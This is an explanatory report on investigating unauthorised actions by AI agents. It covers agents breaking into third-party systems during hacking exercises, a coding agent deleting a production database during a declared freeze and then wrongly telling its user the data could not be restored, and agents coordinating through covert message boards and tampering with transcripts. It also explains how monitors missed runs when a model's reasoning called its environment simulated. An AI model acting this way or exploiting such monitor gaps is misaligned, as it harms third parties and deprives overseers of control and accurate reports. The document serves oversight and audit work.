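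The best evidence was that visitors with links to OpenAI came to the wiki and the agents' activity then stopped abruptly, as Nolan describes, which a prankster could hardly have arranged. Other accounts make the timing less clear. Antena 3's *Cum au evadat în roi agenții AI de la OpenAI*, which relays a Reuters report, reports that OpenAI employees visited repeatedly after the incident. In Willison's timeline, the edits fall to zero on 22 June, but one more burst follows on 1 and 2 July.

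OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own. In a statement on 5 September, a day after the researchers published, it referred to the "wiki incident, where our agents wrote to several internet sites" (reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). It didn't comment on the details or say when it had found out. According to Nolan, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki.

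The researchers identified the right company, but outsiders can't identify the runs or the staff who started them without OpenAI's records. The researchers could only infer that these agents were a different group from the Hugging Face attackers. Fortune (2026) explains that the wiki agents had permission to use the web, while the attackers had to escape from a closed environment.

Other people used the wiki's data to look for more cases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, had his own agent search for the odd names and repeated phrases. By 10 September his group of volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, but much of it had not been independently confirmed, and most of the new sites had no known operator. When asked about reports that its agents had used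 ten more sites, OpenAI told ITPro that its review was continuing (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

Repeated phrases are decent evidence that the same group of agents used two sites, at least until the phrases become public and anyone can copy them. Searching for them is also biased towards finding agents that resemble the ones already found. It could easily miss agents from another company, with different tasks and habits.

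Sometimes outsiders can work out an agent's task but not who ran it. *Incident Investigations*, a series from the nonprofit research group Transluce, describes agents that used public web services to analyse a recording by the pianist Erroll Garner. They were trying to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI models, and one of them had spread its code over 42 web addresses. Transluce lists the model and operator as unknown, as it does for a set of searches through historical newspapers. Another report in the series names the models, which include MiniMax M3 and Grok 4.5, but this doesn't identify the operator, because a model's developer is often not the one running it.

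Even a website's owner can find it hard to identify who acted on it. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) reports unauthorised edits, attempts to misuse a note-taking tool and millions of automated requests. After examining its own systems, Wikimedia confirms that OpenAI's agents were active on its platforms, but says only that it believes the particular edits and requests came from agents that OpenAI operated. It also complains of the effort that attribution took. It adds that the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May, a claim that would need separate evidence even if OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*, OpenAI is reviewing the activity with Wikimedia but has not independently verified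 any link to the outage.

Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that Wikimedia wants AI companies to run their systems in a way that lets website owners easily identify those systems. A label written by the agent itself wouldn't be enough, given what happened with the German administrator's name. The operator's gateway would have to attach the label, with a signature that website owners can check and a run number that lets the operator find the transcript. Wikimedia could then send OpenAI run numbers instead of a list of activity it suspects came from OpenAI's agents. Agents that bypass the gateway would still have no label, and website owners would most want to identify those agents.

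## Deciding whether an agent's action was authorised

Run numbers and signed labels can show which agent changed a record and for whom it was working. The reviewer still has to decide whether the agent had permission. Permission could mean that the system allowed the action, that someone approved it, or that it was something the approver meant to allow. Logs often don't distinguish between these, for example when a system marks an entry "authorised" only because the account had the necessary rights.

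A valid token doesn't prove that an agent's action was authorised. Surapani and colleagues would have the reviewer check whether the right person authorised this action on this target, within the intended scope and in the current circumstances.

### An approved action that nobody meant to approve

Suppose accounts payable at the wholesaler opens a ticket: "Some suppliers are in the system twice under different spellings, and we have paid two invoices twice. Please merge the duplicates." Lindner, the purchasing manager, passes it to supplier-agent. An hour later her phone shows "Merge 46 duplicate suppliers?" above a list of the paired names. She reads the first dozen pairs and taps "Approve".

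The agent merged 46 pairs of supplier records because it treated a shared address as proof of a duplicate. Forty of the pairs are one company entered twice. The other six are separate companies at the same address, such as a haulage firm and a packaging business in the same yard. Each pair now has one supplier number and one bank account, so Thursday's payment run will send the haulage firm money owed to the packaging business.

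The accounting system allowed all 46 merges because supplier-agent has the right to merge records. Lindner approved them all, and she has the authority to approve changes to supplier records. But the ticket and the question on her phone both show that she meant only companies that were in the system twice, and six of the merges don't fit that description.

Her approval can't reasonably cover the six pairs, because the agent wrongly described them as duplicates when it asked her. She should still have read the list, which included them, and her manager may want to tell her so. A reviewer who stops at the approval will also miss the faulty address rule, which the agent may apply again next month.

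### What to compare the action with

The reviewer has up to four things to hold the action against:

| Source | What it contributes | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | What someone asked the agent to do | They rarely list every step the task needs |
| Standing policy | Limits that apply to every task | Its authors could not foresee every case |
| Recorded approval | Who agreed to what, and when | It may be vague, or come from someone with no authority to give it |
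| Change ticket | Why anyone wanted the change | It often describes a problem without naming the remedy |

These sources can conflict. Surapani and colleagues note that a user may ask for something the operator's policy forbids, and that an operator may connect an agent to tools a particular user has no right to use. A party should not pass on more authority than it has. If company policy bars Lindner from deleting a supplier with unpaid invoices, she can't authorise supplier-agent to do it.

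Often none of the four sources mentions the step. Suppose supplier-agent saved a copy of the supplier list before merging. Nobody asked for that, but it is a sensible precaution if the copy stays on the company's server. If the agent put the copy on a public file-sharing site instead, the reviewer should not treat the lack of instructions as permission. She can ask whether the task needed the step, whether anyone can undo it, and whether it affected people who had no part in the arrangement.

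### Rules that a program can check

A program can do some of this comparison. Nian and colleagues call a rule structural if a machine can check it against recorded fields. Besides finding that the agent complied or violated the rule, the program may find that the log lacks a field it needs, which leaves the rule undecidable. The wholesaler might have these rules:

| Rule | What the log must contain | Result for the 46 merges |
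|---|---|---|
| A purchasing manager must approve a merge beforehand | The approval, the approver's role, both times | Complied |
| One approval may cover at most 50 merges | The approval's number on each merge | Complied |
| Merged records must have the same tax number | Both tax numbers before the merge | Six violations |
| After reading bank details, an agent may not contact an outside address unless it has removed them first | Network calls, labels on the data the agent read, a record of the removal | Undecidable, because the log doesn't label the data |

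The log contains enough information to check three of the four rules, so the wholesaler scores 75% on what Nian and colleagues call the structural policy decidability rate. The score measures how many of the rules can be checked from the log, not whether the agent followed them, and a company could raise it to 100% by dropping the last rule. The more practical danger is that a program will report "no violations found" for a rule it could not check. The program should list such rules separately so that someone can add the missing field to the log or check by hand.

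A program can't directly judge whether two records describe the same company, so somebody at the wholesaler made that judgement once, when writing the rule about tax numbers, and the program applies the rule instead. The rule catches the six bad merges, but it would also flag a supplier that got a new tax number when it changed its legal form, and a person would have to clear that case. Other rules, such as "Do no more than the task requires", are harder to turn into an automated check because there is no field to test.

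Nian and colleagues measure the delay between a violation and its discovery separately from whether the log contains enough information to tell if the rule was broken. If the wholesaler runs its checks on Fridays, it will correctly identify the six merges, but only a day after the money has gone.

### Who was at fault in the Claude cases

In the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations, the reviewer has little besides the task instructions to judge authorisation by. According to Anthropic, none of the four prompts specified which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the "flag", the hidden piece of information it had to find. All four incorrectly stated that the model had no internet access.

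In an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then searched more widely and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It wrote that the company's website was real and reachable, then downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. It treated the company as a permitted target because the names matched and the exercise network led there.

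A reviewer can decide whether the intrusion was authorised without determining what the model believed. The model got in because the company's security was weak, which is permission only in a very narrow technical sense. Nobody had approved the company as a target, and Anthropic could not have done so by naming it in the prompt, because only the company could authorise an attack on its own systems.

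Blame is harder to assign. In July Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew of to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). The exercise was designed to have the model break into something, without prescribing how. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a lifelike target did not prove that the model had left the exercise. Anthropic and its partner Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither had noticed that the connection was open. Anthropic also thought that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated the scope.

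The case against the model is that Opus 4.7 eventually noted in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. In September Anthropic called this reckless, because the model almost never questioned its assumption that it had permission. Most clients would expect a human tester who found a live database of 433 users to stop and ask.

Mythos 5 made a different mistake. It understood the limit of its authority but misjudged, or explained away, the facts that put its actions outside it. It wrote early on that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated (a later section covers the experiments on what the models believed). The internal research model mistook neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets and treated them as in scope. Even if they had been, an invitation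 to attack one target doesn't extend to somebody else's.

Anthropic's later tests seem to support its July claim about scope for Opus 4.7 but make it doubtful for Mythos 5. When Anthropic re-ran Opus 4.7 from points in the transcript without changes, the model acted against the real site in about 69% of runs. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and nearly all of those runs involved only reading. A note from the operator cut it to zero. In simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour and the models correctly believed the setting was fake. Still, a written limit evidently didn't restrain Mythos 5 reliably.

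The early version of Opus 4.6 is the strongest case for blaming the operator. It accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work because of another misconfiguration. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run. It also found a third party's machine, used a password from a file there to become administrator, and read one person's personal information. The operator had left it no way to end the task, but it could still have stopped attacking.

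None of the break-ins was authorised. A reviewer would do better to record two findings than to choose between the accounts. The first is that the operators were at fault for the open connection and the missing scope. The second is that the models behaved badly in treating silence as permission or dismissing signs that their targets were real. That finding also concerns Anthropic, which omitted from Mythos 5's final training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It now considers that omission a mistake.

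### A stated limit that the agent ignored

In one case from ordinary use, the operator did state a limit. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his account on X, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, and had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted the application's production database, which held live records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones.

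The system allowed the deletion, but Lemkin had explicitly forbidden it, so judging it unauthorised takes almost no interpretation. However, the freeze existed only as text in a conversation. If Replit's software had stored it as a setting with start and end times, a program could have flagged every change made during the freeze, and the database could have rejected those changes.

### Approval from those who cannot give it

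An approval counts only if the approver had the authority to give it. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its broad rights for someone who lacks them. If Ruiz, the accounts payable clerk, is not allowed to release payments but asks ledger-agent to do it, the accounting system checks the agent's rights and lets the payment through. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the clerk had the authority to release the payment.

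The agents that attacked Hugging Face set up an approval procedure among themselves, with owners, holds and vetoes. Wijk and colleagues describe a team that had placed a modified copy of its target software in a cache. When the copy vanished and the agent that "owned" it did not respond, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for vetoes and then uploaded a backup. The owner later thanked it. None of these agents had any right to plant the software, so their approval of one another's actions did not make those actions authorised, even though human engineers manage changes in much the same way.

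Some agents later signed their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 had posted public keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages. One agent seems to have acted on a signed order without checking the signature. Even a valid signature would have shown only which agent sent the order. A reviewer who finds "approved, signature valid" in a log should still ask what gave the signer the authority to approve.

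This kind of approval can mislead reviewers too. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described it as temporary diagnostics. The AI reviewer that analysed the transcript for the investigators did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too. Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that either reviewer had deliberately downplayed the incident.

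The board's approval may help explain why the agent went ahead, but it doesn't affect whether the agent was allowed to. A company that uses AI reviewers should give them a list of who can approve each kind of action, and have them report approval from anyone else as a fact about the agents' motives.

Unlike approving an action, refusing to take part in one requires no special authority. One agent had found email credentials on a machine the agents had broken into, and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a restricted dataset. 38148c, the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed this as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent appears to have complied. The veto prevented some harm. If 38148c had agreed, the email would still have been unauthorised.

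### What to record beforehand

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by the chain of parties behind it, the operation, the target, the data sent, the scope that someone delegated, the time and session, and the evidence of where the request came from. Software can log the operation, target and data as the agent acts. The scope has to be on file earlier, in a place where the agent can't edit it. For a task like the supplier merge, that means:

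- the purpose, preferably in the words of the ticket
- the systems and records the agent may change, with a statement that everything else is out of scope
- any temporary bans, such as a code freeze, with their start and end times
- the people who may approve exceptions, and which exceptions each may approve
- what the agent should do if it can't complete the task
- for each approval, the exact question and list that the approver saw

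Statements collected afterwards are weak evidence of what was authorised. Once the haulage firm has the packaging firm's money, Lindner has a reason to remember her instructions as narrower than they were. A model's answer can also depend on how the question is put. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access the real company's system, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no such permission.

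A scope can also be too narrow. If supplier-agent needed approval for every corrected postcode, Lindner would be unlikely to read all the requests. The wholesaler could let the agent correct addresses freely and require her approval for merges, deletions and new bank details. Each merge request could show the two records side by side, including their tax numbers.

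## Finding violations in logs too large to read

Sommer read every line of Brandt's session before nine in the morning, but nobody can read all the records of a large AI company. OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Even at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest rate OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues, language models would take about 59 years to read 50 petabytes of plain text. Much of the data is presumably not text, so the real figure would be lower, but OpenAI still has to choose what to read.

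Even one transcript can be too long for a person to read. At 250 words a minute, a transcript of five million tokens takes about 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators had six days at OpenAI and roughly 1,300 transcripts, which would take one person about 180 years to read if they were all that long.

Companies can also leave their logs unread. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic cases, the company that caused the harm held the main record and examined it only after an outside event prompted it to. The oldest of the Claude break-ins happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August.

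With logs of this size, a reviewer has to decide which records to open and estimate what the others contain.

### What a random sample can find

The simplest method is to draw some records at random and read them properly. If N records contain k violations and the reviewer reads n of them, each violation has a chance of n/N of landing in her sample. Her chance of seeing at least one is about

1 − (1 − n/N)^k

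This assumes that she recognises every violation she reads.

Harms drew 25 of 195 session reviews at random. If one of the 195 was bad, he had a 13% chance of picking it. With five bad reviews, his chance of picking at least one was about 50%. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a control often fails, but it doesn't work for rare events. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, and six of them contained a break-in. A reviewer who had sampled those runs at random would have faced these odds:

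| Runs read | Chance of finding at least one of the six | Chance of finding the Mythos 5 run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.7% | Almost zero |
| 10,000 | 36% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 55,400 | 95% | 39% | 13% |
| 134,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 90% |

She would have to read 55,400 runs, 39% of the total, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. Even then she would probably miss the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, because four of the six runs hit the same company and she would most likely find one of those. To be 95% sure of finding one particular run, she would have to read 95% of the records.

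Suppose she reads 1,000 runs and finds nothing. If the true share of bad runs is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 3/1000. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n clean records, the true share is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Her clean sample is therefore compatible with up to about 420 bad runs among the 141,006, which is 70 times as many as Anthropic found.

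A company that reports finding no violations should therefore disclose how many records it searched and how. METR (2026) wrote in August that it had done an initial scan of its own evaluations and "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The wording is suitably cautious, and METR promised more detail, but readers can't tell how much reassurance to take from the scan until they know its size and method.

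Sampling works better for measuring how common a behaviour is. Anthropic measured how often its models had excused reckless or dishonest acts in training on the grounds that the environment was simulated. The rate was about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, so a simple random sample would have needed about 12,000 episodes for a 95% chance of including even one case. But the behaviour was concentrated in certain tasks that involved operating a computer or website, where the rate was about 0.65% early in training and about 460 episodes would have been enough. Anthropic sampled these families of tasks separately and weighted the results by each family's size. This saves a lot of reading, as long as the reviewer already suspects where the behaviour occurs.

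### Rules, anomalies and AI readers

Suppose supplier-agent completes 30,000 runs a year at the wholesaler, and in one of them it changes a supplier's bank account because of a fraudster's email. There are several ways to look for that run:

| Method | How it could find the run | Why it might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 300 runs | The run happens to be in the sample | There is a 99% chance that it isn't |
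| Keyword or rule filter | A rule flags every new bank account without a recorded call to the supplier | The agent falsely recorded a call, or nobody thought of the rule |
| Anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal activity | The agent changed ten times as many accounts as on other nights | A single change looks like ordinary work |
| Review by a language model | The model notices that the sender's address differs from the one in earlier emails | The agent's explanation for the change persuades the model |

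Filters take little enough compute to run over every record, but their results depend on the search terms. OpenAI's first selection of records for Wijk and colleagues missed most of the relevant activity because it relied on signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. Agents could take part in the attack without leaving any particular one of those signs. A later search for the message board's address did much better because agents could hardly use the board without that address.

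Checking the entries a filter discards can also reveal violations. The package server's storage area, which agents used as a message board, held about 20 million entries. Wijk and colleagues kept the 1.2 million that began with "zz", which agents put at the start of their messages. They then worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the other 18.8 million. These did not look like deliberate messages, but judging by a random sample, over 90% were related to cheating on hacking tasks. The filter was therefore a good way to find messages, but using it to measure misuse of the server would have missed most of the misuse.

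Anomaly detection needs a baseline of normal activity. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes profiling what agents do and looking for attributes that stay the same across many tasks. The institute found that this helped it better understand how agents fail. A reviewer could use such a profile as the baseline and read the runs that differ from it most. Almost any baseline would have worked on the dormant German wiki because it had so little normal activity.

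Comparing each agent with its peers works badly when misconduct is common. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, over 90% quickly joined in, so a program that made this comparison would have flagged the few that stayed away. Comparing the agents with earlier runs might not have helped much either, because OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

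### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic began its first search on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access during a hacking exercise. Reading them at ten minutes each would have taken about 23,500 hours, or 13 years of one person's work. Anthropic instead relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents typically decide for themselves where to look and which leads to follow. It says it did this because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

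The agentic search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed them in August, while assembling material for METR's independent investigation. When it scanned them, it found the fourth incident, which involved the early version of Opus 4.6. That run was from January, about three months before the earliest of the others.

A reviewer could not have found this incident by reading the original transcripts more carefully. The chance of finding a violation is the chance that its record is in the searched set, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer recognises it. Replacing a reviewer who recognises 90% of violations with one who recognises 99% would make each of the six runs more likely to be found, but the chance for the Opus 4.6 run would still be zero, because its transcript wasn't among those searched. Checking the reviewer's work on the 141,006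 runs wouldn't reveal that this transcript was missing either.

Anthropic may have made such a gap more likely by starting from the runs in which it believed internet access was possible, since the incidents had happened because it was wrong about which machines were connected. A safer starting point is a list that doesn't depend on anyone's understanding of the network, such as every run the company's computers launched.

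For its second search, Anthropic cast a deliberately wide net of about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many. They included everything from the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments, and the logs of subagents, which are agents that other agents start. The search had two stages:

1. A scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
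2. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but the opening scan limits what Claude could find. The scan could miss an agent that deletes an internal database, or agents that exchange messages on an internal server, because their transcripts may contain no public address. The phrase "similar or worse severity" also does not rule out less serious cases.

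Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the method, especially as the company already knew about them when it ran the search. Even if they were a random selection of all such incidents, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would catch all four one time in twenty. If reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage rejected and found no violations, there could still be up to about 470,000 transcripts with violations among those rejected, by the rule of three.

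A better test is to plant known violations. The company could add 300 transcripts with staged break-ins to the logs before the search begins. If the search flagged all 300, its miss rate for violations of that kind would be below about 1%. The result would be only weak evidence about kinds of violation that nobody staged.

### The cost of false alarms

If Claude wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless transcripts at the second stage (an assumed rate, not Anthropic's figure), it would produce 9,200 false alarms alongside the seven real runs, or about 1,300 for each real one. Checking the alarms at ten minutes each would take a team of ten about four weeks, and some of them would probably start closing alarms the way Voss closed session logs.

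Without the first stage, the same error rate would have produced 481,000 false alarms, so filtering in stages saves a lot of work. But each stage also misses some real violations. If the opening scan catches 95% of violations and Claude recognises 90% of those, the search finds about 86%. The company could have another model recheck the 9,200 alarms, but if that model also recognised only 90% of the real cases among them, the total would fall to 77%.

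A monitor can easily catch every violation if false alarms don't matter. Anthropic ran the classifiers that guard its released models against misuse on the transcripts of the first three incidents. They all triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before the end of the instructions, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would presumably trigger on any harmless hacking exercise too. Anthropic doesn't use them in its hacking evaluations because they flag so much.

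A more tolerant filter can let attacks through. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" whose classifier blocks dangerous actions but is told to allow intended hacking exercises. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic thinks this may be because the research model's attack looked unusually like a regular exercise.

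### How far to trust an AI reviewer

Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of their reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, often with one agent directing a tree of others. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but many were hard to understand, and the agents often failed to highlight the most important findings.

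The agents also made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, as it did with the malicious code change described in the previous section. The investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

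Simple checks can catch some of an AI reviewer's errors. A program can compare the number of transcripts the reviewer opened with the number it received, which would expose missing data. The company can also require the reviewer to quote a passage for every finding and have a program check that the passage exists. Neither check helps when a reviewer quotes correctly but accepts the agent's excuses.

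Counts by AI reviewers depend heavily on the wording of the question. When Wijk and colleagues asked which agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, the count came to at least 20%. Earlier estimates used looser criteria, which also included some other tampering with the scoring, and came to around 50%. The reviewing model was also so unreliable at separating attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter logs that Wijk and colleagues combined the two in one chart. Anthropic also used language models to grade its results and could not check all of the grading by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between experiments than in absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison.

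An agent's reasoning can mislead a reviewer even without a deliberate lie. Anthropic tested part of its offline monitoring, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the first three Claude incidents. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the transcript, and a second filter checks what it flags. The monitor worked well on Opus 4.7, flagging about half of its actions during the attack. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because that model kept writing that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the rate rose to about 50%.

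Flagging one percent of the roughly 1,900 actions in that run would still produce about 19 flags, yet Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. This makes sense if false flags are common in long runs. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, 85% of harmless runs of that length will contain at least one flag. A company that can't investigate them all has to limit itself to runs with a higher share of flagged actions, and Mythos 5's reasoning kept that share low.

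Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would create a different gap. The monitor caught the internal research model, but probably only because the model's reasoning described the harm. It flagged nothing in the user's messages, tool calls or results. A company should run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate any run that either version flags. That doubles the reading and could double the false alarms, to 18,400 on the earlier assumption. Anthropic plans to make the monitor more robust and, in the meantime, runs an extra classifier on internal use, with instructions aimed at this kind of incident.

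The AI reviewer may also have a reason to mislead, or at least tend to side with other agents. About 5% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of Sol, the model that later analysed the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have detected any. Anthropic likewise used Claude to search for misconduct by Claude. This is a weaker check than having two administrators review each other's sessions, since the administrators are at least different people. A model from another developer would be more independent, but an AI company might hesitate to show its transcripts to a competitor's model.

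The main argument for AI reviewers is that people can't do the work. Wijk and colleagues write that a similar investigation without them would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. This is a convincing reason to use even a poor reviewer, since the realistic alternative was to leave almost all the transcripts unread, but it doesn't make the reviewer's conclusions more accurate. The few hours people have are probably best used on the flagged cases, the planted ones, and a random sample of those the AI reviewer judged harmless.

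Thorough reading by AI is expensive too. The Hugging Face investigation used roughly $300 of computing credit per transcript. At that price, reading the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's second search would have cost about $2.8 billion. The actual cost would probably be lower, because most transcripts are probably much shorter than those from the attack, and Wijk's agents will have read many of theirs more than once. Even so, a company that reads millions of transcripts will have to read most of them less thoroughly than Wijk and colleagues did.

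### Which cases to investigate first

A successful search leaves the company with cases that need closer investigation. Asianet Newsable, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That figure includes tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make their models misbehave, so it isn't a count of break-ins. Even a small rate of bad behaviour produces many incidents over hundreds of thousands of runs.

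OpenAI told ITPro that it orders its review by severity and by the type of impact on a third party, and that it also examines lesser abuse such as spam-like activity. By early October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to Reuters. The review costs the company over $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting.

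Putting outside victims first is reasonable, because they may not know what happened and can't protect themselves until someone tells them. But OpenAI can rank a case by severity only after finding it and reading at least part of the record. In June its agents accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data about bushfires. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September and informed the state government after a 48-hour review. By then it had already notified Australian authorities of other cases, including a break-in at a Medicare statistics portal. Bot Mutiny reports that the Guardian attributed the delay to the volume of data.

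Activity that looks like spam may also deserve a higher place in the review queue than it gets. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a message board, and agents leaving odd notes on a neglected website look much like spammers at first. A reviewer should move such a case up if the notes contain passwords or assign work to other agents.

The order should also reflect how much harm a quick warning can still prevent. Suppose one agent deleted a customer database in June, and its owner has since restored it from a backup. Another agent posted a working password for a small company's server yesterday. The deletion was more severe, but the small company should get the first call because it can still change the password.

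## Rebuilding the sequence of events

An investigation usually starts from the damage. For example, someone finds a wrong account number in a payment file and has to trace it back to its source, using records that several programs wrote for other purposes.

### Tracing back from the damage

A provenance graph shows which processes (running programs), files, messages and accounts affected which others. The full graph of a busy computer is too big to read, so an investigator builds only the part that leads to the damage. She starts with the damaged object and a time by which she knows it had been damaged, then reads the log backward. Whenever she finds an event that could have changed something already in her graph early enough to contribute to the damage, she adds the event and its source.

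Suppose the wholesaler's treasury notices at 10:10 that its payment file contains a wrong account number. The log has six events, which the investigator reads from the bottom up:

| Time | Event | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | Mail program saves the attachment rates.xls | Adds the mail program |
| 10:02 | Import program reads rates.xls | Adds rates.xls |
| 10:03 | Backup program copies the payment file | Skips it, because copying a file doesn't change it |
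| 10:04 | Import program writes to the payment file | Adds the import program |
| 10:05 | A clerk's text editor saves settings.txt | Skips it |
| 10:06 | Import program reads settings.txt | Skips it |

In the three remaining events, the mail program saved the attachment, the import program read it, and the import program then changed the payment file, so she should look at the email next. The import program read settings.txt two minutes after writing to the payment file, so nothing in settings.txt can explain the wrong number.

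She can also trace forwards to find out what else the attachment affected. The backup program copied the payment file a minute before the import program changed it, so the company can restore the file from that copy.

If the email came from another computer in the company, the investigator has to continue the trace in that computer's log. King, Mao and colleagues, in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, extend the method to several machines. This works only if the investigator can use both machines' records to match the message one sent with the message the other received.

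### How false links make the graph swell

Backward tracing can include events that could have affected a file but didn't. Suppose the mail program has been running for three weeks and has received 9,000 emails. The log records data entering and leaving the program, but not which email produced which file. Backward tracing therefore adds all 9,000 emails as possible causes of rates.xls, along with whatever affected each of them. Files that many programs read and write add possible causes in the same way.

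Researchers measured the problem in March 2003 on a computer they had deliberately left open to attackers. One day's log contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from an altered login program left 5,281 objects, still too many to check by hand. Hiding files that programs only read reduced this to 575. The researchers then ignored four busy shared files, such as the command history, along with small helper programs that only returned a result to the program that started them. That left 24 objects, and the intruder's route in through the web server was easy to see.

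Some of these filters are safer than others. Hiding a file that nobody changed during the period loses nothing, because it can't have carried anything from the intruder. But an intruder could have passed something on through a busy shared file, so an investigator who hides that file may miss a link in the sequence of events.

Other methods try to remove false links without dropping whole files. One splits a long-running program's work into units, such as one per email, so that rates.xls depends only on the email it came with. The logging software must then be able to detect where each unit begins and ends. *DEPIMPACT* (Xiao, 2022) instead tries to identify the critical links in a large graph and the points where the attack entered.

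Another way to shrink the graph is to ignore weak influences. For example, one program may add a file name to a folder that another program later lists. The name could in principle affect the second program, but an intruder would find it hard to exploit ordinary software with a file name alone.

AI agents undermine that assumption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote their messages as directory names, and other agents listed the directories and often carried out the requests in them. A filter that drops links between agents that name directories and agents that list them would have hidden most of their communication.

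### What a transcript adds

For a single agent run, the transcript already gives much of the sequence, so an investigator can start from the harmful tool call and read backwards. Everything the model read before the call could have affected it, so the problem of false links returns, but the chain of thought often mentions the email or file that the model was reacting to. An operating system's log has no equivalent. (How far to believe such reasoning is a matter for the next section.)

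An agent's transcript doesn't show why another agent sent it a message. To find out, the investigator has to identify the sender, open its transcript at the point where it wrote the message, and work backwards. In a case with many agents, the investigator ends up with a set of transcripts linked by the messages and files the agents exchanged.

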